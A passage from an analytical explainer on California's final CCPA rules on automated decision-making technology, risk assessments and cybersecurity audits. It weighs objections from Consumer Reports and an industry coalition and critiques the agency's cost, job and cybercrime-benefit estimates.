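The Network Advertising Initiative (NAI, 2025), an advertising trade group that did not sign the joint letter, acknowledged the gap the draft would have filled. It wrote that advertising based on a business's own data might use ADMT to process personal information but was not subject to the notice and choice requirements for cross-context advertising.

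The joint letter contains no argument about the appeal exception, the hiring exception or the contents of notices, but its signatories complained that the agency had disregarded whether businesses could meet the cost and operational requirements of three articles of the draft, including the one on ADMT. The coalition's 2022 filing contains a more developed argument about opt-outs, but it concerns browser signals for opting out of the sale of data, which is a separate right.

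### Consumer Reports' objections

Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products and campaigns for consumers, argued that the act required an advertising opt-out. Gedye and colleagues pointed out that the act calls for opt-out rights covering ADMT "including profiling", and defines profiling to include automated analysis of a person's preferences, interests and behavior. A shop that studies its customers' purchases to choose ads for them is profiling them in this sense. They wanted each company to offer its own setting, rather than one signal that would switch off such advertising everywhere, because people may want personalized offers from some companies and not others. They noted that companies already give people tools to manage marketing under federal laws on email and telephone calls.

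The CPPA's summary of comment 538 follows this passage almost word for word. The agency answered that it had removed the advertising provisions to simplify implementation for businesses, and did not dispute the commenter's reading of the act. Consumer Reports and CCIA disagree about whether profiling must lead to a decision about a person before the opt-out applies. Consumer Reports has the plainer reading of the definition of profiling, but the act gives the opt-out for "decisionmaking" technology, so CCIA's view is also possible.

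Consumer Reports also asked the agency to delete the trade secret protection it had added to the notice and access provisions in May 2025. Gedye and colleagues argued that a business could keep its code secret and still describe how its system uses personal information, which categories affect the result and what kind of output the system produces. They expected a company selling a hiring tool to tell potential customers these things anyway. They cited Theranos as an example of abuse, because the blood-testing company's founder invoked trade secrets to explain why she had hidden its use of other manufacturers' equipment.

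Some businesses thought the new protection was too weak and asked to withhold all intellectual property and confidential business information. The CPPA refused both. It said businesses must still provide the required information but need not include trade secrets. This leaves unclear what happens if a business claims that the required information is itself a trade secret. The risk of such a claim is probably small for broad categories of data and greater for explanations of a system's logic.

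The agency had also deleted a duty to notify people after an adverse automated decision, so a rejected rental applicant must now remember the notice they received when they applied. Gedye and colleagues wanted the duty restored because it would have reminded people of their right of access when they were most likely to use it. The CPPA again said it had made the change to simplify implementation.

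Another deleted section would have required businesses that used certain systems to analyze faces, voices or other physical traits to check whether those systems worked as intended and did not discriminate. Consumer Reports cited journalists' tests of a hiring tool, Retorio, whose assessment of an applicant changed when the applicant put on glasses or a headscarf. The CPPA said businesses using these systems as ADMT for significant decisions would still have to assess the risks and comply with the opt-out and access requirements. But an employer may be able to refuse the opt-out under the hiring exception. And if a recruiter properly reviews the tool's assessments, the tool is not ADMT, so applicants have no right to an explanation under these rules.

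## Risk assessments, cybersecurity audits and the cost estimates

In a risk assessment, a business weighs the privacy risks of a planned use of personal information against its benefits. The agency kept requiring these assessments for several kinds of profiling and training after it removed the opt-out for them. It also kept the yearly cybersecurity audits, which make up most of the estimated cost of the rules.

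### Uses that require a risk assessment

The table compares the California Privacy Protection Agency's November 2024 draft with the final rules, using the changes the agency listed in its final statement of reasons. The last column shows whether people can opt out of each use under the final rules on automated decision-making technology.

| Use of personal information | Assessment in the November 2024 draft | Assessment in the final rules | ADMT opt-out |
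|---|---|---|---|
| Selling or sharing it | Required | Required | No, but the CCPA gives a separate opt-out |
| Processing sensitive information, such as health data or precise location | Required, except for some routine personnel tasks | Required, with one more personnel exception | No |
| Using ADMT for a significant decision | Required | Required, with narrower definitions | Yes, with exceptions |
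| Profiling applicants, workers or students through systematic observation | Required | Required if software draws inferences about them | No |
| Profiling people in public places | Required | Required only for inferences from their presence in a sensitive location | No |
| Profiling for behavioral advertising | Required | Not required | No |
| Training certain systems | Required if the system was capable of a listed use | Required if the business intends a listed use | No |

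Suppose a warehouse company monitors its employees and uses software to infer which of them are unreliable. The company must assess the risks even if a manager makes every decision, because this duty doesn't depend on whether the software counts as automated decision-making technology.

Sensitive locations include healthcare facilities, food pantries and places of worship. A company that infers people's medical interests from their visits to clinics must assess the risks, but one that only delivers goods there does not. The draft also covered a grocery chain that tracked shoppers' phones over Wi-Fi, an example the agency deleted when it stopped covering public places in general.

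The change from "capable" to "intends" matters most for general-purpose AI, which is capable of many things. The agency also removed generative models and deepfakes from the list of training uses. Training a chatbot on customers' messages no longer requires an assessment by itself, though it may if the messages contain sensitive information. Training a facial-recognition system on people's photographs still requires one.

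The online shoe shop from the earlier example can advertise its own socks to past customers without a risk assessment, but it needs one if it shares their purchase records with an advertising network.

### What the assessment contains and what the agency receives

Under both texts, the business must identify its specific purpose, the information it will use, how long it will keep that information, roughly how many people are affected and who else will receive the information. It must also identify the benefits, the possible harms and its safeguards. The agency's list of harms includes discrimination, higher prices, stigma and emotional distress. The draft also required the business to address the quality of data used in ADMT and AI and how each safeguard would reduce the harms, but the agency dropped both requirements.

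The final rules also still require a business to consider benefits and harms, but no longer require it to document them in its risk assessment report, which is the document the agency can demand. This will make careless assessments harder to detect, because an investigator could read about the purpose, the safeguards and the decision to go ahead without learning how the business weighed the benefits against the harms.

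The draft prohibited a business from going ahead if the privacy risks outweighed the benefits. The agency replaced this prohibition with a statement of the CCPA's goal for risk assessments.

The agency also shortened the yearly filing. Under the draft, a business would have had to send the agency a certification and an abridged version of each new or updated assessment, including its purpose and safeguards. Now it must send the number of assessments, the types of use and information they covered, and an executive's declaration under penalty of perjury. The agency or the Attorney General can still demand the full report, but the business has 30 calendar days to provide it instead of 10 business days.

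Businesses have until 31 December 2027 to complete an assessment for uses that began before the rules took effect and are continuing. The first filing is due on 1 April 2028 and covers 2026 and 2027. Businesses must review each assessment at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change.

### Who needs a cybersecurity audit

A business needs a yearly audit if it earns at least half of its revenue from selling or sharing personal information. It also needs one if its revenue exceeds the CCPA's threshold and, in the previous year, it processed the personal information of at least 250,000 people or households, or the sensitive information of at least 50,000 people. A client alert by the law firm Wiley, *California Finalizes Pivotal CCPA Regulations on AI Cyber Audits and Risk Governance*, puts the revenue threshold at about $26.62 million.

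The auditor may be an employee but must be independent of the work under review and cannot rely mainly on management's assurances. The draft listed 18 parts of a security program for the auditor to examine, including multi-factor authentication, encryption, limits on staff access, software updates and backups. The agency deleted one item and split another in two, so the final list also has 18. The audit report must describe weaknesses and the business's plan to fix them.

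The draft gave every business 24 months to complete its first audit. The final rules set deadlines by annual gross revenue:

- **More than $100 million in 2026:** the first audit covers 2027, and the report is due by 1 April 2028.
- **Between $50 million and $100 million in 2027:** the first audit covers 2028, and the report is due by 1 April 2029.
- **Less than $50 million in 2028:** the first audit covers 2029, and the report is due by 1 April 2030.

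### The joint letter's objections to the audits

In the joint letter that CalChamber published, the coalition and the other signatories called it "a massive cybersecurity risk" to require businesses to submit their audits to the agency every year. A collection of reports on the weaknesses of thousands of companies would attract hackers, but the November 2024 draft required businesses only to certify each year that they had completed an audit, not to submit it. The certification had to state the months the audit covered and be signed by a board member or senior executive. The final rules also require only a certification, now from an executive under penalty of perjury.

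The signatories may have confused the audits with the risk assessments, which businesses would have had to submit in abridged form. Even in those submissions, the draft rules let a business leave out information that would compromise its security.

The coalition's complaint about controls was stronger. It wrote that security work follows risk, while the agency had listed controls that businesses must either implement or replace with something "equivalent". The draft allowed for risk to some extent. It called for a program appropriate to the business's size, complexity and use of data, and required auditors to assess the listed parts "as applicable". But if a part did not apply, the audit had to explain why it was unnecessary and how the business's other safeguards were at least as secure. A business that wrote no software would have had to provide this explanation for secure coding.

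The CPPA thought some commenters had misread the draft as requiring an audit of every item on the list. It still deleted the requirement to explain omissions and clarified that the auditor decides which parts apply. The report now has to cover only the weaknesses that the auditor thinks increase the risk to personal information. These changes address much of the signatories' objection.

The signatories also complained that the audit rules lacked "any kind of link" to established security frameworks. The draft let a business reuse an audit or assessment done for another purpose if it met all of the agency's requirements or if the business added whatever was missing. But the business had to explain how the earlier work met each requirement, and the provision named no framework.

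The final provision gives the example of an audit that uses the National Institute of Standards and Technology's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0. The agency also removed the duty to explain how the earlier work meets the rules. It refused to treat using a framework as compliance in itself, because a company can adopt one without an independent check of its work. That reason is sound, since the CCPA requires the audits to be thorough and independent.

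Finally, the signatories doubted that the agency could "pore over annual submissions from tens of thousands of companies". The agency's own budget supports their doubt. In *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, prepared for the agency, the economists Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024) expected more than 52,000 businesses to submit documents. They allowed for half of one analyst's time to review them, at $63,000 a year. Half of a 40-hour week is about 1,040 hours a year, or 72 seconds per business.

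That might be enough to check that a certification has arrived, but not to read an abridged risk assessment. The objection was therefore fair for the risk assessment filings in the draft, but it is much weaker now that businesses send mainly counts and declarations. It was never a good objection to the audits, because the independent auditor, not the agency's staff, judges each company's security.

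### The cost to businesses

The agency revised its economic estimates after it narrowed the rules. The table uses the comparison in its final statement of reasons.

| Estimate | Original | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cost over ten years | $9.725 billion | $4.835 billion |
| Jobs lost in the first year | 98,000 | 92,000 |
| Jobs gained by the tenth year | 233,000 | 358,000 |
| Benefits in the first year | $1.5 billion | $1.0 billion |
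| Benefits in the tenth year | $66.3 billion | $111 billion |
| Benefits over ten years | $186 billion | $282 billion |

The joint letter's signatories cited a cost of $3.5 billion, the original estimate for the first year alone. They said the true cost was in the tens of billions because the estimate counted only businesses based in California.

The estimate left out many companies. Genest and Williams (2024), in *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA*, a review for the California Chamber of Commerce, noted that the 52,326 businesses it counted all had employees in California. This excluded, for example, a Texas company that only sold to Californians online. They thought adding such companies would raise the first-year cost by "potentially several billions of dollars", and that more realistic pay rates would add over $1 billion.

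This still falls well short of tens of billions in one year. The original estimate averages about $67,000 per business. At that average, a first-year cost of $20 billion would require almost 250,000 additional businesses, but Genest and Williams wrote of tens of thousands. The claim is more plausible over ten years, because out-of-state companies could roughly double the agency's original total of $9.725 billion. The signatories did not specify a period or show a calculation.

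The coalition may also have been thinking of lost productivity. Genest and Williams argued that discouraging even a small fraction of ADMT use could cost tens of billions of dollars a year. They started from a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI could raise global output by 7 percent, but had no measurement of how much the rules would slow AI adoption. They were right that the official estimate, which covered mainly labor costs, left out lost productivity, but their figure for the loss is a guess.

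The agency's final ten-year cost estimate is half the original, and audits account for 71 percent of the final total. The agency estimated that only 5,233 businesses, or 10 percent of those covered, would have to comply with the narrower ADMT rules. It also expected each audit to take 25 percent fewer hours because the requirements were lighter.

Part of the reduction came from a changed assumption rather than from the changes to the rules. The agency had assumed that audits would take 30 percent fewer hours at companies already using a security framework. It then applied the 30 percent cut to every company, reasoning that existing law required reasonable security. For a company without a framework, the estimate for a 100-hour audit fell to 75 hours because of the lighter rules, and then to 52.5 because of the new assumption. But some companies lack the security that the law requires, and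 their audits may take longer.

### The claim about jobs

The signatories wrote that the official estimate of about 100,000 lost jobs was "likely low by orders of magnitude". California had roughly 18 million payroll jobs at the time, so the official estimate was about half of one percent of them. "Orders" implies a factor of at least 100, so the signatories were in effect predicting that the rules would likely eliminate about ten million jobs or more, over half of the state's total.

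The reason they gave does not support the claim either. They again pointed to the companies missing from the estimate, but those companies had no employees in California, so they had no jobs of their own to cut there. Some might stop selling to Californians, which could harm local suppliers or customers.

The official estimate of job losses may be too high or too low because it depends heavily on an economic model. Behnke and colleagues projected that $3.5 billion in direct costs would reduce investment by $31 billion in the first year, almost nine times as much. After the agency halved its ten-year cost estimate, its estimate of first-year job losses fell by only 6 percent.

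The signatories were right that the projected harm extended into the next decade. According to Genest and Williams, the original assessment projected that job losses would peak at 126,000 in 2030. But the signatories left out that the same assessment projected later job gains from an expected fall in cybercrime.

### The benefits of less cybercrime

The California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) put a dollar value on only one benefit, the reduced risk of cybercrime against businesses. It could not reliably measure what consumers would gain from more control over their information or less discrimination. Behnke and colleagues thought most of the benefits were ones the agency had not measured.

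To estimate the savings, the economists projected reported cybercrime losses to 2036. They multiplied these by five, assuming that victims report only 20 percent of losses, and assumed that the rules would prevent 12.6 percent of the total. For 2036, they projected reported losses of $105.2 billion and estimated savings of about $66.3 billion.

Genest and Williams found an error in the projected growth of reported losses. The economists had divided the total percentage increase since 2016 by the number of years, then compounded the result as if it were a yearly growth rate. For corporate data breaches this gave 66 percent a year, while the correct rate was about 30 percent. Losses from breaches had grown roughly sixfold between 2016 and 2023, but compounding 66 percent over those seven years would make them grow 35-fold. With Genest and Williams's corrected rates, the projection of reported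 losses in 2036 falls from $105.2 billion to $9.2 billion.

With this error corrected, the savings in 2036 would still be about $5.8 billion if the economists' other assumptions hold, compared with an original average cost of about $1 billion a year. Without the fivefold multiplier, which rests on a 20 percent reporting rate, the savings would be about $1.2 billion. Genest and Williams pointed out that this rate came from a study of ransomware, which made up about 1 percent of the losses in 2023, and that it measured the share of crimes reported, not the share of dollars lost. Unreported crimes may well involve smaller losses on average.

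Genest and Williams also challenged the assumption that the rules would prevent 12.6 percent of losses. The figure came from an IBM report that compared the cost of data breaches at companies with staff shortages, complex systems or poor compliance with regulations. They argued that the new rules would not directly change any of these. That slightly overstates the case, because an audit can reveal that a company is not complying with existing security law. But they also noted that one of the few relevant studies in the assessment's bibliography found no evidence that strong audits led to fewer successful attacks.

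The agency's final estimate of the benefits over ten years was even higher, at $282 billion, although the agency had made the audits less demanding and postponed many of them. It explained that savings would keep growing once the rules were fully in force, but that was also true of the original draft. A likelier explanation is that the ten-year period now starts a year later, in 2028. One more year of growth at the mistaken 66 percent rate would raise the tenth-year benefit from $66.3 billion to about $110 billion, close to the agency's new figure of $111 billion.
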